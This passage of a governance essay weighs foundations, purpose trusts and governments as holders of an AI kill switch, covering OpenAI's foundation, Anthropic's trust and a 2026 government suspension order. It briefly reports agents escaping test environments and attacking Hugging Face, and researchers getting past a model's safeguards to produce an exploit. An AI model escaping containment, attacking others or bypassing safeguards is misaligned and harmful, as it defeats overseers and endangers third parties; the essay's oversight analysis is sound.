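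A foundation can overrule a company's board, though. The Novo Nordisk Foundation has about 28 per cent of the drug maker's shares but 77 per cent of the votes. In October 2025 the foundation wanted faster changes than the company's directors would accept, and the company's chair and six other directors announced they would leave. The next month, shareholders elected the foundation's chair to replace the company's. The dispute was commercial, and no rival company was offering investors and staff a way to take the whole business elsewhere.

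### November 2023

OpenAI's nonprofit board was in a weaker position when it used a similar power. OpenAI began in 2015 as a nonprofit laboratory and created a for-profit subsidiary in 2019 to raise money. The nonprofit's board had full control of the business. Ebrahim, who studies nonprofit accountability at Tufts University, notes that Microsoft had invested billions without getting a seat on that board.

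On 17 November 2023, four of the six members of OpenAI's nonprofit board dismissed the chief executive, Sam Altman, saying he had not been "consistently candid" with them. No shareholder had a right to overrule them. But Microsoft offered to hire Altman and anyone who followed him, and more than 700 of roughly 770 employees threatened to accept unless the board resigned. Many employees also expected to profit from a planned sale of staff shares, which the crisis had put in doubt. Within five days OpenAI agreed to take Altman back, and three of the four directors who had dismissed him left the board.

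A law firm hired by OpenAI later concluded that the board dismissed Altman because trust had broken down, not because of concern about product safety. The dismissal was not a failed attempt to halt a model. However, Helen Toner, one of the directors who left, has said that Altman gave the board inaccurate information about safety processes, so the loss of trust may have been partly related to safety.

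The episode is still relevant to a kill switch because the board's legal power depended on people who were free to leave, and a wealthy partner was ready to employ them. A foundation that ordered a long halt might face the same threat, particularly if it explained as little as the board did in 2023. However, staff have less reason to revolt against a short delay to one model than against the loss of a popular chief executive.

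### The settlement of October 2025

In December 2024 OpenAI proposed separating the nonprofit from the business and leaving the nonprofit to make grants. Investors had a strong interest in the change. Ebrahim reports that the $6.6 billion raised in a late 2024 funding round would turn into debt unless OpenAI converted to a more conventional company.

The attorneys general of Delaware and California could object to OpenAI's restructuring, and they used that power to negotiate. The California Office of the Attorney General's *Attorney General Bonta Issues Statement on OpenAI’s Recapitalization Plan* (2025) describes a year and a half of investigation and extensive negotiations. OpenAI made 20 commitments. The nonprofit became the OpenAI Foundation, and the business became a public benefit corporation called OpenAI Group. Not For Private Gain's *Statement on OpenAI’s Restructuring* (2025) compares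 the result with the earlier structure.

| | 2019 to 2025 | OpenAI's proposal of December 2024 | Settlement of October 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Does the mission outrank profit? | Yes | No | Only in safety and security decisions |
| What does the nonprofit control? | Management of the business | Nothing beyond a minority shareholder's rights | Safety and security decisions, and the choice of the company's directors |
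| Can the attorneys general reach the business? | Yes, through the nonprofit | No | Yes, through the nonprofit's powers and the 20 commitments |
| Does the nonprofit govern artificial general intelligence (AGI)? | Yes | No | No, beyond the powers above |

The mission is to ensure that AGI, roughly a system with the full range of human abilities, benefits all of humanity. In safety and security decisions, the company's directors must consider only that mission, and not shareholders' financial interests "or any other interest", according to the Delaware Department of Justice's *AG Jennings completes review of OpenAI recapitalization* (2025). This duty is much stricter than that of an ordinary public benefit corporation, which only has to balance its purpose against returns.

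Ebrahim doubts that it will protect anyone, because OpenAI's filing with the tax authority no longer says that AI should benefit humanity "safely". The omission matters somewhat, because a director's duty is to the mission as written. But OpenAI's Charter, a statement of principles from 2018, already gave the mission without that word, and the settlement deals with safety separately. The mission's vagueness is a bigger problem. A director who gave no thought to profit could still refuse to halt a model, sincerely believing that humanity benefits most if OpenAI builds AGI first.

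In its Charter, OpenAI does promise to stop competing with, and start assisting, any safety-conscious project that comes close to building AGI before OpenAI does. The attorneys general made the company adopt the Charter, but *Not For Private Gain* points out that the promise isn't in the company's certificate of incorporation, where it would have to be to bind the company legally.

### Control through Class N stock

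The Foundation appoints the company's directors through Class N shares, which only it holds. It also received 26 per cent of the ordinary stock, worth about $130 billion at the time. Ebrahim infers from this stake that the nonprofit gave up nearly three-quarters of its control. That seems wrong, at least for the choice of directors, because the Class N shares are separate from the ordinary stock. *We got California to intervene about OpenAI’s corporate switch from nonprofit status* (Aguilar and Bracy, 2026), written by two campaigners who want more scrutiny of OpenAI, notes that the Foundation could sell all its ordinary shares and still control the board.

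Other shareholders have some power to resist the Foundation, because a two-thirds vote can remove up to a third of the board in any twelve months. On the October 2025 figures, and assuming one vote per ordinary share, the Foundation could not block such a vote alone. But its opponents would need about 90 per cent of everyone else's shares, which they could not reach without Microsoft's 27 per cent of the company. Shareholders could use the vote to punish a director, but it would be a poor way to take over the company because the Foundation would choose the replacements.

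A more serious weakness is that nine of the Foundation's 11 board members also sit on the company's board. Most of them would therefore be voting on their own dismissal if the Foundation considered removing the company's directors. Hansmann and Thomsen associated good performance in Denmark with distance between the foundation and the company, and this arrangement is close to the opposite. Ebrahim prefers the model of *The Philadelphia Inquirer*, a newspaper organised as a public benefit corporation and owned by a separate nonprofit institute.

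The Foundation also benefits financially if OpenAI grows quickly. Not For Private Gain put the Foundation's stake at close to $200 billion by September 2026. The Foundation holds a warrant as well, a right to receive more shares if the company's share value rises at least tenfold within 15 years. A long halt could cost the Foundation a large sum that it intends to spend on charitable work. Its directors can't keep the money for themselves, but they may well feel that curing diseases is worth some risk.

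### The Safety and Security Committee

The Foundation's stop authority belongs to its Safety and Security Committee. OpenAI created the committee in May 2024 to make recommendations to the board (OpenAI, 2024). Altman was one of its four original members but has since left. Zico Kolter, who directs the machine learning department at Carnegie Mellon University, joined the committee when OpenAI appointed him to the board, and he now chairs it. Under the settlement, the chair can't be a director of the company but can attend all its board meetings and must receive any safety information that its directors get.

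The committee oversees safety practices in both the development and the deployment of models. It can require "mitigation measures", up to and including halting a release, even if OpenAI's own risk thresholds would allow the release. The published terms don't explicitly say whether it can also stop an internal evaluation, though that might count as a mitigation measure. This gap is important because the agents that attacked Hugging Face were still in internal evaluation. Not For Private Gain says that a non-public document from September 2024 apparently describes the committee's powers more fully.

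The committee's authority also covers only OpenAI and the affiliates it controls. Microsoft has rights to OpenAI's technology until 2032, which since the settlement have included AGI. A halt ordered by the committee might not stop Microsoft from running a model it already had.

Most of what the public knows about the committee's use of its power comes from Kolter's testimony on 12 May 2026 in Elon Musk's lawsuit against Altman and OpenAI. Kolter said there were "two times where we sort of formally requested a delay of models". On many other occasions, the committee delayed a release by asking for more information before its final review. He reported no pushback.

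This is evidence that a foundation can restrain a developer. It also suggests why this power works better than the one the board used in 2023. If a model can't be released until the committee finishes its review, members can delay it by asking another question, much as the holder of a renewable authorisation can delay it by not signing. But Kolter did not say which models were delayed, for how long or why. It is much easier to delay a release by a few days because test results are missing than to refuse one that the company badly needs.

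Сизов (2026), in *OpenAI додає до своєї ради директорів відомого борця зі штучним інтелектом*, relays a TechCrunch report that the committee has the final say on releases, including Astra's in early September. If so, it let OpenAI release a model that the company had classed as having critical cyber capabilities. There may have been good reasons for this, but Kolter had not commented publicly on the recent security incidents, and OpenAI did not respond when TechCrunch asked what he thought of its approach to safety since those incidents.

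### What the committee can find out

The committee consists of part-time directors, and Not For Private Gain found no public evidence that it has its own staff. The company must supply the Foundation with people and resources at no charge, but the agreement setting out how is secret. The Foundation had no chief executive in September 2026 and had made its first full-time hires only that March. Bret Taylor, who chairs both boards, testified that the company is the part of OpenAI that "ensures safety" and described the nonprofit as a "grantmaking organization".

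The OpenAI Foundation's hiring fits Taylor's description. Its advertised jobs include grants officers, accountants and a head of communications. One is for a programme officer in AI model safety, but it is listed under AI resilience, one of the Foundation's grant-making areas. *Come build the OpenAI Foundation* sets a goal of investing at least $1 billion over a year. A small part of that sum would pay for a capable oversight staff.

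Without its own investigators, the committee learns mostly what the company tells it. Nobody outside OpenAI has established what the committee knew before July 2026 about agents escaping their test environments. Kolter was entitled to any safety information the company's directors received. Either those directors heard nothing and the reporting system failed, or Kolter received a warning and the committee did too little to stop the evaluation. Either failure is easier to excuse in May than after 27 June, when OpenAI's responders advised that the evaluation could continue. OpenAI has said that the committee is overseeing the company's investigation of the incident, which is awkward because the committee's own conduct may be at issue.

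The committee could also hear from employees directly, if they felt safe to speak. In October 2026 Korbak, Wang and Balesni, three safety researchers whom OpenAI had just dismissed, wrote to the committee and two other internal bodies. In *OpenAI cannot make AI safe on its own*, they say that they had acted within the company's norms and that colleagues were now afraid to raise concerns or work with outside experts. One of them had been coordinating with board members on an agreement between companies to keep models' reasoning open to monitoring. This is their side of a dispute about their conduct. But the company can dismiss the employees the committee relies on for bad news, and nothing in the published settlement protects them.

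Some directors also have business ties. *OpenAI Report Card*, a critical assessment published a year after the settlement, says that board member Adam D'Angelo has a personal stake in Cerebras, a chip company with a $20 billion OpenAI contract. D'Angelo was on the safety committee when the settlement took effect. The assessment also says that Taylor runs a company that is a business partner of OpenAI. The mission-only duty therefore requires some directors to ignore their own interests as well as those of shareholders, though these ties don't prove that anyone has made a bad safety decision.

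### Changes since September 2026

The settlement gave the Foundation a year to have a second director who did not also sit on the company's board. In July, David Vélez of Nubank and Robin Vince of BNY joined the boards of both the Foundation and the company (Dina, 2026, *OpenAI adds two banking CEOs to its board as an IPO looms*). Both run companies that are OpenAI customers.

On 9 September, about six weeks before the deadline, the OpenAI Foundation appointed Paul Christiano to its board. Christiano led alignment research at OpenAI until 2021 and later founded the Alignment Research Center, a nonprofit that studies how to keep advanced AI in line with human interests. He joined the safety committee and became a non-voting observer on the company's board. *OpenAI Report Card* calls this the bare minimum. That is fair in terms of numbers, since two directors out of 11 can't outvote the rest,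 but one expert without a seat on the company's board matters much more on a committee that had four members a year earlier.

In *Personal statement on joining the OpenAI board* (2026), Christiano puts the risk of a catastrophic and irreversible loss of control over AI at 4 per cent within a year and 15 per cent within three. He does not think the industry, including OpenAI, is on track to reduce that risk to an acceptable level. He joined the board because he thinks OpenAI could lower the risk considerably if it acts well, and he writes that other members of the committee and the company's leaders take the problem seriously. He also asks outsiders to judge developers by behaviour they can verify.

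This is a large part of OpenAI's case. The Foundation describes Christiano as an independent voice and says that people ready to challenge prevailing assumptions strengthen its governance. It maintains that it controls the company and that the committee's remit covers safety practices across all of OpenAI. OpenAI can also point to Kolter's two delays, which met no resistance. The National's *OpenAI rules out 2026 IPO as Sam Altman flags AI safety risks* (2026) reports that the company has ruled out a stock market listing in 2026, which also supports its case because a listing would bring in more shareholders who expect growth.

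An annual public report on the company's progress towards its mission would let outsiders check some of this. The first was due around the end of October 2026. It had not appeared when Not For Private Gain reviewed the 20 commitments in September, and OpenAI does not seem to have published it since. The group had asked OpenAI to include what the committee was told about each incident, when the committee had used its powers and what staff it had. These facts would be the most useful to anyone deciding whether to trust a foundation with a kill switch.

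### Who can sue a foundation that fails to act

The Delaware attorney general represents the beneficiaries of the state's nonprofits, and OpenAI's beneficiaries are "all of humanity". In principle, she could sue if the committee left a dangerous model running for commercial reasons. California's attorney general has similar powers over charities that operate there. Both can also enforce the 20 commitments. Senior company executives must be available to meet the attorneys general at least every quarter, and OpenAI must give 21 days' notice before certain changes that would weaken the Foundation's control.

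Few people other than the attorney general can sue a foundation for neglecting its duties. California law gives that right to a charity's directors and officers, to people with a contractual or property interest in its assets, and to anyone the attorney general authorises. Fear of what a model might do does not generally give a person the right to sue. If an attorney general lacks the time, expertise or political will to act, a neglectful foundation may go unchallenged.

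Musk, who had co-founded OpenAI and given it tens of millions of dollars, sued as a donor in 2024, claiming that its leaders had betrayed its charitable purpose. *Musk v. Altman* went to trial in a federal court in California in spring 2026. The suit had not undone the restructuring by that autumn, but it forced Kolter and Taylor to testify and made the directors' business interests public. However, Musk also owned a rival developer, and letting donors sue freely would give competitors a way to harass a foundation whenever it made a difficult decision.

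Delaware law also lets shareholders sue a public benefit corporation's directors for neglecting its purpose if they hold at least 2 per cent of its stock. A stake that size in OpenAI, which was valued at more than $500 billion in early 2026, was worth over $10 billion. Once a company is listed, $2 million of stock is enough. A listing would put more commercial pressure on OpenAI, but it would also let many more investors sue over its mission.

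These rules encourage the Foundation to stop a model when in doubt. An attorney general can challenge the Foundation for leaving a dangerous model running, while investors have little basis to complain that the company's directors ignored profits in a safety decision, because the settlement requires them to. A company that holds its own kill switch usually has an incentive to keep the model running when in doubt. This difference will matter only if directors believe that an attorney general might sue.

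### The foundation in the three test cases

Part-time directors can't convene in the few minutes available during a fast incident, and they have no direct access to OpenAI's servers. But the committee could prepare by requiring the company to install an automatic halt, approving the conditions that trigger it, and insisting that nothing restarts without the committee's consent. A foundation could also employ duty officers around the clock, as hospitals and power companies do, though there is no public sign that OpenAI's foundation has done so. Even then, its order would stop only OpenAI's own systems, not agents running on other firms' models.

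A foundation is much better suited to cases where the danger is uncertain and stopping would lose revenue. Its directors have weeks to weigh the evidence, and their duty to consider only the mission requires them to disregard the lost revenue. A foundation with its own investigators and no stake in the company would probably be a better judge than the developer. The OpenAI Foundation has a stake worth nearly $200 billion, a board that mostly doubles as the company's, and little visible capacity to check what the company says. I expect it would delay a release for some weeks if Kolter and Christiano were worried. I am much more doubtful that it could hold out for a year with staff leaving and Microsoft objecting, given the events of 2023.

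If officials demand a politically motivated halt, a foundation has fewer government contracts to lose than a developer has. But they could send the order directly to the company, as they did with Anthropic in June 2026, and the Foundation has no power to make OpenAI disobey. The Foundation could obstruct the order only if the company could not operate the switch without the Foundation's key. Officials would then turn to the Foundation itself, whose tax exemption depends on the federal government and whose directors answer to elected attorneys general. Christiano also advises a centre within the Commerce Department, which administers export controls. He recuses himself there from matters involving OpenAI, but a committee meant to resist political pressure would be safer without the connection.

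## A purpose trust as holder

A trust begins when a person, the settlor, transfers property to trustees. The trustees become its legal owners but must follow a document called the trust deed in using it. Most deeds name beneficiaries. If a grandmother leaves money in trust for a child and the trustee spends it on himself, the child can sue, and a court can make the trustee repay it. The deed of a purpose trust names no beneficiaries and instead gives the trustees an aim to pursue.

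Trustees can hold almost anything the settlor owns. A developer could give them a cryptographic key, a contractual right to order a halt, or shares in the company. The key or the contractual right would let them stop a model themselves, while shares would only let them vote. Anthropic, which has the best-known purpose trust in AI, gave its trustees a single share.

### Who can sue the trustees

English judges long refused to uphold most purpose trusts. In *Morice v Bishop of Durham* (1804), the judge held that there must be somebody "in whose favour the court can decree performance". Charitable trusts were an exception because the attorney general could sue on their behalf.

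Several legislatures have since allowed other purpose trusts by providing a substitute for the missing beneficiary. Jersey and the Cayman Islands require an enforcer, a person whose job is to take the trustees to court if they fail to follow the trust's purpose. Delaware law lets the deed name such a person, and a court can appoint one if the deed does not.

A deed can also create a trust protector, who is not a trustee but has specified powers over the trust, often including the power to replace trustees or veto changes to the deed. For a kill switch, a protector is probably more useful than an enforcer. Like a foundation's directors, trustees who wrongly judge a model safe have probably not broken any rule, so an enforcer would lose in court, but a protector could replace them.

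Either role works only if the person filling it wants the trustees to do their job. In *Anthropic Long-Term Benefit Trust*, Morley, Berger and Simmerman (2023) described the arrangement they had helped design as Anthropic's outside lawyers. The company could enforce the trust, and so could groups of stockholders who had held enough stock for long enough. These enforcers have much more reason to sue trustees who interfere too much with the business than trustees who interfere too little.

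A purpose trust is also more private than a foundation.

| | Foundation | Non-charitable purpose trust |
|---|---|---|
| Changing the rules | A public authority or court usually has to approve a change of purpose | The deed decides who can change what |
| Publicity | Usually registered, often with public accounts | The deed and accounts can stay private |
| Supervision | A public official or authority | An enforcer or protector, or a court if somebody with standing brings a case |

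A settlor can use this freedom to write a deed that nobody can amend, or one that the settlor's friends can easily amend. Outsiders who can't read the deed can't tell which kind they are relying on.

### Anthropic's five classes of stock

Anthropic created its Long-Term Benefit Trust in 2023 as a Delaware purpose trust, and redesigned the structure around the trust before selling shares to the public. Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (26 October 2026), the document a company files before a US listing, sets out five classes of stock. *Anthropic After the IPO* (Zinner, 2026) reports that the share sale closed on 20 November and raised nearly $120 billion, including a private sale to suppliers. The final prospectus kept the division of votes that Anthropic had proposed in October.

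| Class | Who holds it | What it votes on | Share of profits? |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | The public and the co-founders, among others | 49.9 per cent of the general vote, however many shares exist | Yes |
| E | Employees other than the co-founders | Certain limited matters | No |
| F | A company owned by the seven co-founders | 50.1 per cent of the general vote | No |
| N | Mainly business partners, including Amazon and Google | Nothing, unless the law requires a vote | Yes |
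| T | The trust | Electing and removing a majority of the directors | No |

Stockholders decide most matters by general vote, including the election of three of the seven directors. The trust elects the other four, so the founders' majority doesn't let them choose the whole board.

Lichtenberg (2026) explains in *Anthropic’s dual-class share structure borrows ideas from Mark Zuckerberg, Elon Musk* that a majority of the founders decides how their single Class F share votes, so while all seven remain, any four can settle a general vote. If they can't agree, the share's votes split in the same proportions as the public's, so a proposal that won 60 per cent of the Class A votes would get 60 per cent of the total. The share disappears once the holding company has had fewer than three founders in it for 90 days.

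Class F shares pay their holders nothing, but the holders still have a financial stake in the company's profits. Each co-founder also owns about 240 million Class A shares, worth about $20 billion at the $83 offer price. Each has pledged to give away 80 per cent of their equity, which weakens the personal motive, but a long halt would still reduce the amount they could give.

### The trustees and their directors

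The trust has five positions, one of which was vacant when Anthropic filed its final prospectus. According to Zinner, the existing trustees appoint new ones by majority vote after notifying a committee of the company's board. In January 2026 Anthropic said that trustees are selected "in consultation with Anthropic" and have no financial stake in the company. Trustees serve one-year terms, renewable without limit.

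This gives the trustees considerable independence from investors but less from one another. A majority can remove a difficult colleague within a year by not renewing their term. Under the published terms, the company can't choose a trustee, but it learns of each candidate early enough to object.

The four trustees in October were Neil "Buddy" Shah, who runs the Clinton Health Access Initiative; Richard Fontaine, who runs a national security think tank; Ben Bernanke, the former chairman of the Federal Reserve; and Christopher Stubbs, a Harvard physicist. Bernanke had joined in June and Stubbs in October, so half the trustees had served for less than six months. Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar, whose appointment Anthropic had announced in January, was no longer on the list. None of the four is known mainly for work on AI safety. Paul Christiano, who is known for that work, was one of the first five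 trustees, but he left in 2024 and now sits on the OpenAI Foundation's safety committee.

loops (2026), in *Anthropic's corporate structure*, an analysis of the company's charter before the listing, identified three directors whom the trust had elected: Reed Hastings, the co-founder of Netflix; Chris Liddell, a former White House official; and Vas Narasimhan, the chief executive of the drug company Novartis. The fourth seat had been empty since Jay Kreps stepped down in May. That left three trust directors and three others, and the charter let the chief executive break a tie. From May until at least early October 2026, then, the trust had the right to a majority of the board without actually having one. During that time the US government forced Anthropic to withdraw two models, and the company prepared to go public.

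The trust's majority is conditional even with all four seats filled because, as Zinner notes, one of the seats has an additional approval requirement.

The company must warn the trust before it takes certain actions, and loops gives as examples transferring a sufficiently capable model to someone else and a change in who owns most of the shares. Advance notice of a transfer helps the holder of a kill switch, because a model that has left Anthropic's servers is much harder to halt. But a model can also be dangerous without being transferred, so a trustee would also need to hear about events that aren't transactions, such as a failed safety test or an agent escaping its test environment.

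The trustees have no authority of their own to stop a model. *Anthropic's IPO reveals who will really control Claude* (Popular AI, 2026) reports that Anthropic explicitly denies them authority over daily management or setting strategy in its S-1. They choose directors and give advice. *Wer bei Anthropic vor dem Börsengang wirklich mitbestimmt* (Bilanz, 2026), a German version of a Wall Street Journal article, describes the trust as able to block important decisions. Any such power over a model's operation would have to work through the directors.

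### From a worried trustee to a halted model

If a trustee becomes convinced that Anthropic should halt a model, at least six things have to happen before the company does so. The times below are rough estimates that assume people are hurrying, not deadlines from any Anthropic document.

| Step | Who has to act | Time |
|---|---|---|
| The trustee learns of the danger | The company, or an employee willing to speak up | Anything from hours to never |
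| The trustees agree to intervene | Three trustees | One day to a week |
| They put their concern to the directors | The trustees | Hours |
| The board orders a halt | Four of seven directors | One day to a week |
| Management passes on the order | The chief executive | Hours, or longer if he objects |
| Engineers halt the model | Staff with access to the servers | Minutes |

Once a trustee knows of the danger, this adds up to between two days and a little over two weeks, and everyone on the list has to cooperate.

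The fourth step is the weakest. Directors of a Delaware company owe their duties to the company and must use their own judgement, so the trustees can't tell them how to vote. Anthropic's directors must also balance stockholders' financial interests against the company's public purpose, whereas directors of OpenAI's business must ignore stockholders' financial interests when deciding questions of safety. Anthropic's directors could conscientiously listen to a worried trustee, weigh the cost of a halt and vote to carry on.

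The trustees could then remove their directors and elect others, but it could take weeks to find suitable people willing to join a board during a crisis to vote for an enormously expensive halt. The seat Kreps left was empty for more than four months in much calmer conditions.

Trustees who care about speed would therefore do better to act before a crisis. They could elect directors who promise to seriously consider automatic halts, and those directors could require management to install them and to report serious incidents to the trust. The trust would then influence how the company uses its kill switch without holding the switch itself.

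### Votes that could end the trust

The founders' 50.1 per cent isn't enough by itself to abolish the trust. Under Delaware law, a board normally has to propose a charter change before stockholders can vote on it, and the trust elects most of Anthropic's board. A class of stock also normally gets its own vote on a change that would harm its rights, and the trust is the only holder of Class T. In the pre-listing charter, loops found a way to convert Class T into ordinary stock, but it required the trust's consent and supermajorities of several other classes. No clause let other stockholders override the trust.

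loops concluded that any way of dismantling the trust must be in the trust agreement, which Anthropic had not published. Anthropic had already acknowledged in 2023 that a sufficiently large supermajority of stockholders could change the trust without the trustees' agreement. It defended this as a failsafe for an experimental design. Some reports have since mentioned a removal threshold of 85 per cent. If that meant 85 per cent of the general vote, the founders would need their own share plus about 70 per cent of the Class A votes, which would make removal difficult without broad support from investors.

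In *Anthropic Files Its S-1* (2026), the writer Zvi Mowshowitz describes a much easier route, concluding from a close reading of the filing that the founders can overrule the trust if the employees join them. The employees' Class E stock carries votes only on limited matters. A month earlier, Business Standard's *Anthropic seeks 50.1% voting control for co-founders ahead of IPO* (2026) had described it as a tie-breaker on some corporate issues.

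If Mowshowitz is right, the trust's survival in a serious dispute depends on whether Anthropic's staff would side with the trustees or with the company's management. At OpenAI in 2023, nearly all the staff backed the chief executive. Anthropic's employees may be more willing to make sacrifices for safety, since many joined the company because of it. They also know more about its models than any outside investor does, so giving them a say is defensible. But a halt long enough to provoke a vote on the trust would threaten their jobs and the value of any shares they own.

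The trust gains power if enough founders leave for the Class F share to lapse. Public investors would then control the election of three directors while the trust kept its four, and Mowshowitz expects that the trust would then run Anthropic. This is a sensible way to handle succession, but it is less reassuring to anyone who thinks the most dangerous systems will arrive in the next few years, when the founders will probably still be there.

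### Why Anthropic built it this way

The argument for the trust starts from a gap in the law. Anthropic points out that public benefit status does not make a company's directors directly accountable to anyone except stockholders. The trust is supposed to supply the missing accountability at "key junctures", when a decision could have consequences far beyond the company. Its trustees don't profit from their choices, and they elect directors who sit in the meetings where the company makes these decisions.

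This is a good reason to prefer the trust to an ordinary board. A trustee who had to approve each experiment would soon see the business as managers do. Choosing directors instead keeps the trustee at some distance from management, and Hansmann and Thomsen found that such distance was associated with better financial performance in Danish foundation-owned companies. The trust has also used its power to choose directors. For example, it appointed Narasimhan, who has overseen the development and approval of more than 35 medicines in a heavily regulated industry.

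Mowshowitz thinks the trust looks like a body for good corporate governance rather than AI safety. The backgrounds of the trustees and their directors support this. A drug company's chief executive has useful experience of holding back a product until the evidence is good enough, but someone on the board also needs to recognise when a model is hiding its capabilities. Mowshowitz also reads the S-1 as playing down both the danger and Anthropic's willingness to pay for safety. Some of this is to be expected because a prospectus is a sales document, but it also sets the expectations of investors who will be unhappy about a halt.

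The secrecy is harder to defend. loops asked Anthropic to publish the trust agreement and a separate voting agreement, which might require the trust to elect directors in certain ways. A company can have good reasons to keep commercial contracts private, but it has much weaker reasons to hide the rules of a body whose main value is that outsiders can trust it.

Other critics worry that guardians like these are too hard to remove. In *AI Corporate Governance and Ben & Jerry's Risk*, Fried and Reiter (2026) name this danger after the ice-cream maker. When the consumer-goods company Unilever bought Ben & Jerry's in 2000, it agreed to an independent board that would protect the brand's social mission and choose its own successors. In 2021 Ben & Jerry's announced that it would stop selling ice cream in Israeli-occupied territory. Unilever got around the decision by selling the Israeli business,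 and the board sued Unilever. Jesse Fried told Fortune in June that anyone designing such an arrangement should "imagine successors who are not as congenial".

Fried's argument reasonably defends the override that troubles Mowshowitz. Trustees who choose their own successors for decades could become foolish or fanatical, and somebody should be able to correct them. But Anthropic's override would give the final word to people with a financial interest in keeping its models running. An independent protector could correct bad trustees without that conflict. The company could also let the trustees halt a model for, say, 30 days, and apply the override only to longer halts. This would still protect the founders from a permanent wrongful stop, and it would give the trustees time to make their case.

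### Money from the company under supervision

A trust that wanted to check a developer's claims would need money to pay investigators. Anthropic's Class T share, which gives the trust its power, pays no dividends, so the trust can't use it to fund them. If the company provides the money, it can cut a troublesome custodian's budget each year without dismissing anyone.

Meta, the owner of Facebook, faced a version of this problem when it created its Oversight Board, an outside panel that reviews the company's decisions to remove or keep posts. In 2019 it put $130 million into an irrevocable trust to pay for the Board, which means that Meta can't take the money back. This gave the Board enough security to rule against its funder. In 2021, for example, the Board upheld Facebook's suspension of Donald Trump but criticised the company for making the suspension indefinite and told it to reconsider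 within six months. Facebook did so and limited the suspension to two years.

An irrevocable gift protects a custodian only for as long as the money lasts. Meta couldn't punish the Board by taking back the first $130 million, but it could have declined to give the further $150 million it promised in 2022, and everyone at the Board presumably knew that.

Removing the dependence would take a larger gift. A custodian that cost $50 million a year and spent 4 per cent of its endowment annually would need an endowment of $1.25 billion. That is a lot for a charity but not for a leading AI developer. According to Lichtenberg, Anthropic has put 846.8 million shares, about 5 per cent of the company, into a Public Benefit Fund. At the offer price those shares were worth about $70 billion, so less than 2 per cent of them would have paid for the endowment. The custodian would have to sell any shares it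 received promptly and invest the proceeds elsewhere, or its budget would fall whenever it halted one of Anthropic's models.

Money also can't widen a custodian's powers. Meta must follow the Board's rulings on individual posts, but not its advice on general policy. In January 2025 Meta ended its fact-checking programme in the United States and relaxed its rules on hateful speech, and the Board could only criticise the changes afterwards. A well-funded trust with no authority to stop a model could do little more than criticise a developer's decision to keep it running.

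### How a trust would handle the three test cases

Anthropic's trust would be too slow for a fast incident, because agents that spread within minutes would finish spreading before three trustees could meet. A trust that held the key directly could employ duty officers, as a foundation could, and let any one of them order a short halt. It would still depend on the developer for most of its evidence, and its key would work only on systems whose owners had agreed to let the trust halt them.

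When the danger is uncertain and a halt would be expensive, the trustees have enough time to go through all six steps. They lose nothing personally by stopping the model, but the company could lose a great deal. Zinner reports that Anthropic has about $900 billion in commitments, mostly for computing power, with $70.7 billion due in the year after September 2026. The trustees could probably win a delay of some weeks if the founders were also worried. If the founders were united against them, the trustees would first have to persuade directors who must take those commitments into account, and might then face a vote to overrule the trust.

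Purpose trusts have an advantage over charities when officials demand a halt for political reasons. A non-charitable purpose trust has no tax exemption to lose, and no attorney general routinely supervises it. Lawyers for wealthy families have long used a "flight clause" to protect property from government seizure. The clause moves a trust to new trustees in another country if a government threatens it. A custodian could hold its key in a trust with such a clause. But moving the trust away from an abusive government would also put it beyond the reach of the courts that might correct abuses by its trustees.

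Anthropic's trust gains little from this advantage, because officials can go straight to the company, as they did in June 2026, and the trust has no key to withhold. Some of the trustees also have professional ties to government. Fontaine's think tank depends on access to officials, and Stubbs belongs to a group of scientists who advise the government on national security. They may be better than most people at recognizing a false security claim, but they would also have something to lose by rejecting it.

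## A national government as holder

At 5:21 p.m. on 12 June 2026, Anthropic received a letter from the US Commerce Department about Fable 5 and Mythos 5, two models it had released three days earlier. According to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), the order barred all foreign nationals from both models, inside or outside the United States, including the company's foreign employees. Anthropic could not reliably tell which of its users were foreign, so it cut off everyone. Axios' *How Amazon and the White House ended Anthropic's Fable* (2026) reports that users had lost access to Fable by about 10 p.m.

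Officials relied on a legal right that the developer, Anthropic, had to honour. Anthropic's engineers did the technical work, and officials never touched a server. A government with such a right does not need to build its own kill switch.

### The legal basis for the June order

The order relied on export controls, the rules on what American companies may send abroad. The Commerce Department can privately notify a company, through an "is informed" letter, that it now needs a licence for a particular export, with immediate effect. The department has used such letters fairly regularly to restrict sales of chip technology to China, but Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic “Export Controls Directive”* calls the breadth of this one unprecedented. In *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI* (2026), the law professor Alan Rozenshtein notes that the government had never before used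 export controls to restrict access to an AI model.

Bloomberg published the letter four days later. The letter cited two provisions. One concerns military-intelligence uses by a defined set of countries, including Russia and China, but the order covered people from every country and identified no such use. The other allows interim controls on emerging technology that is essential to national security. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* questions whether either provision could apply to ordinary users, because they may not be receiving an export at all.

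The law treats releasing controlled technology to a foreigner in the United States as an export to that person's country. But someone who sends Fable a question receives only an answer, not the model's weights or code, and Commerce has traditionally treated cloud computing as a service outside these rules. Commerce's best reply would probably be that a rival can send a model huge numbers of questions and train a copy on the answers, so access gradually releases the technology. The *Harvard Law Review* essay argues that this is unconvincing because the rules don't count handing over a finished program as releasing its source code, even though a patient engineer can partly reconstruct the code from the program. The House of Representatives had also passed a bill in January to extend export controls to remote access, which Rozenshtein takes as a sign that existing law did not clearly cover it.

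Anthropic chose to work with the government instead of suing, according to HSF Kramer (2026). Another company, Legion Legaltech, sued on 23 June.

### The evidence and the restoration

The letter did not explain the danger. David Sacks, a former White House AI adviser, said that a trusted partner of both sides had found a way around Fable's safeguards that could make a cyber weapon work. He said Anthropic had refused to fix the problem or withdraw the model. The partner was Amazon, which invests in Anthropic and supplies it with computing power.

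Anthropic said it had received only verbal evidence of a narrow technique, essentially asking the model to read some code and fix the flaws. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) gives a fuller account. Amazon's researchers had got Fable to identify a number of software vulnerabilities and, in one case, to write code showing how to exploit one. When Anthropic ran the same tasks on other models, several weaker ones found the same vulnerabilities, and every model it tested, including its own small Haiku 4.5, could write the same exploit.

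Anthropic was testing its own defence, but other researchers could easily repeat the experiment. If the result holds, the order was a wrongful stop, because it took a product from hundreds of millions of people and denied attackers almost nothing they couldn't get elsewhere. It also took the models from people using them to find and fix security flaws, a harm that CEPA stresses.

Commerce restored access in stages. On 26 June it let some vetted American organisations use Mythos 5, which has fewer safeguards than Fable and had only been available to selected partners. It lifted the controls on both models on 30 June, and Fable's users regained access the next day. By then Anthropic had trained a new filter that blocks the reported technique more than 99 per cent of the time but also interrupts harmless programming work more often.

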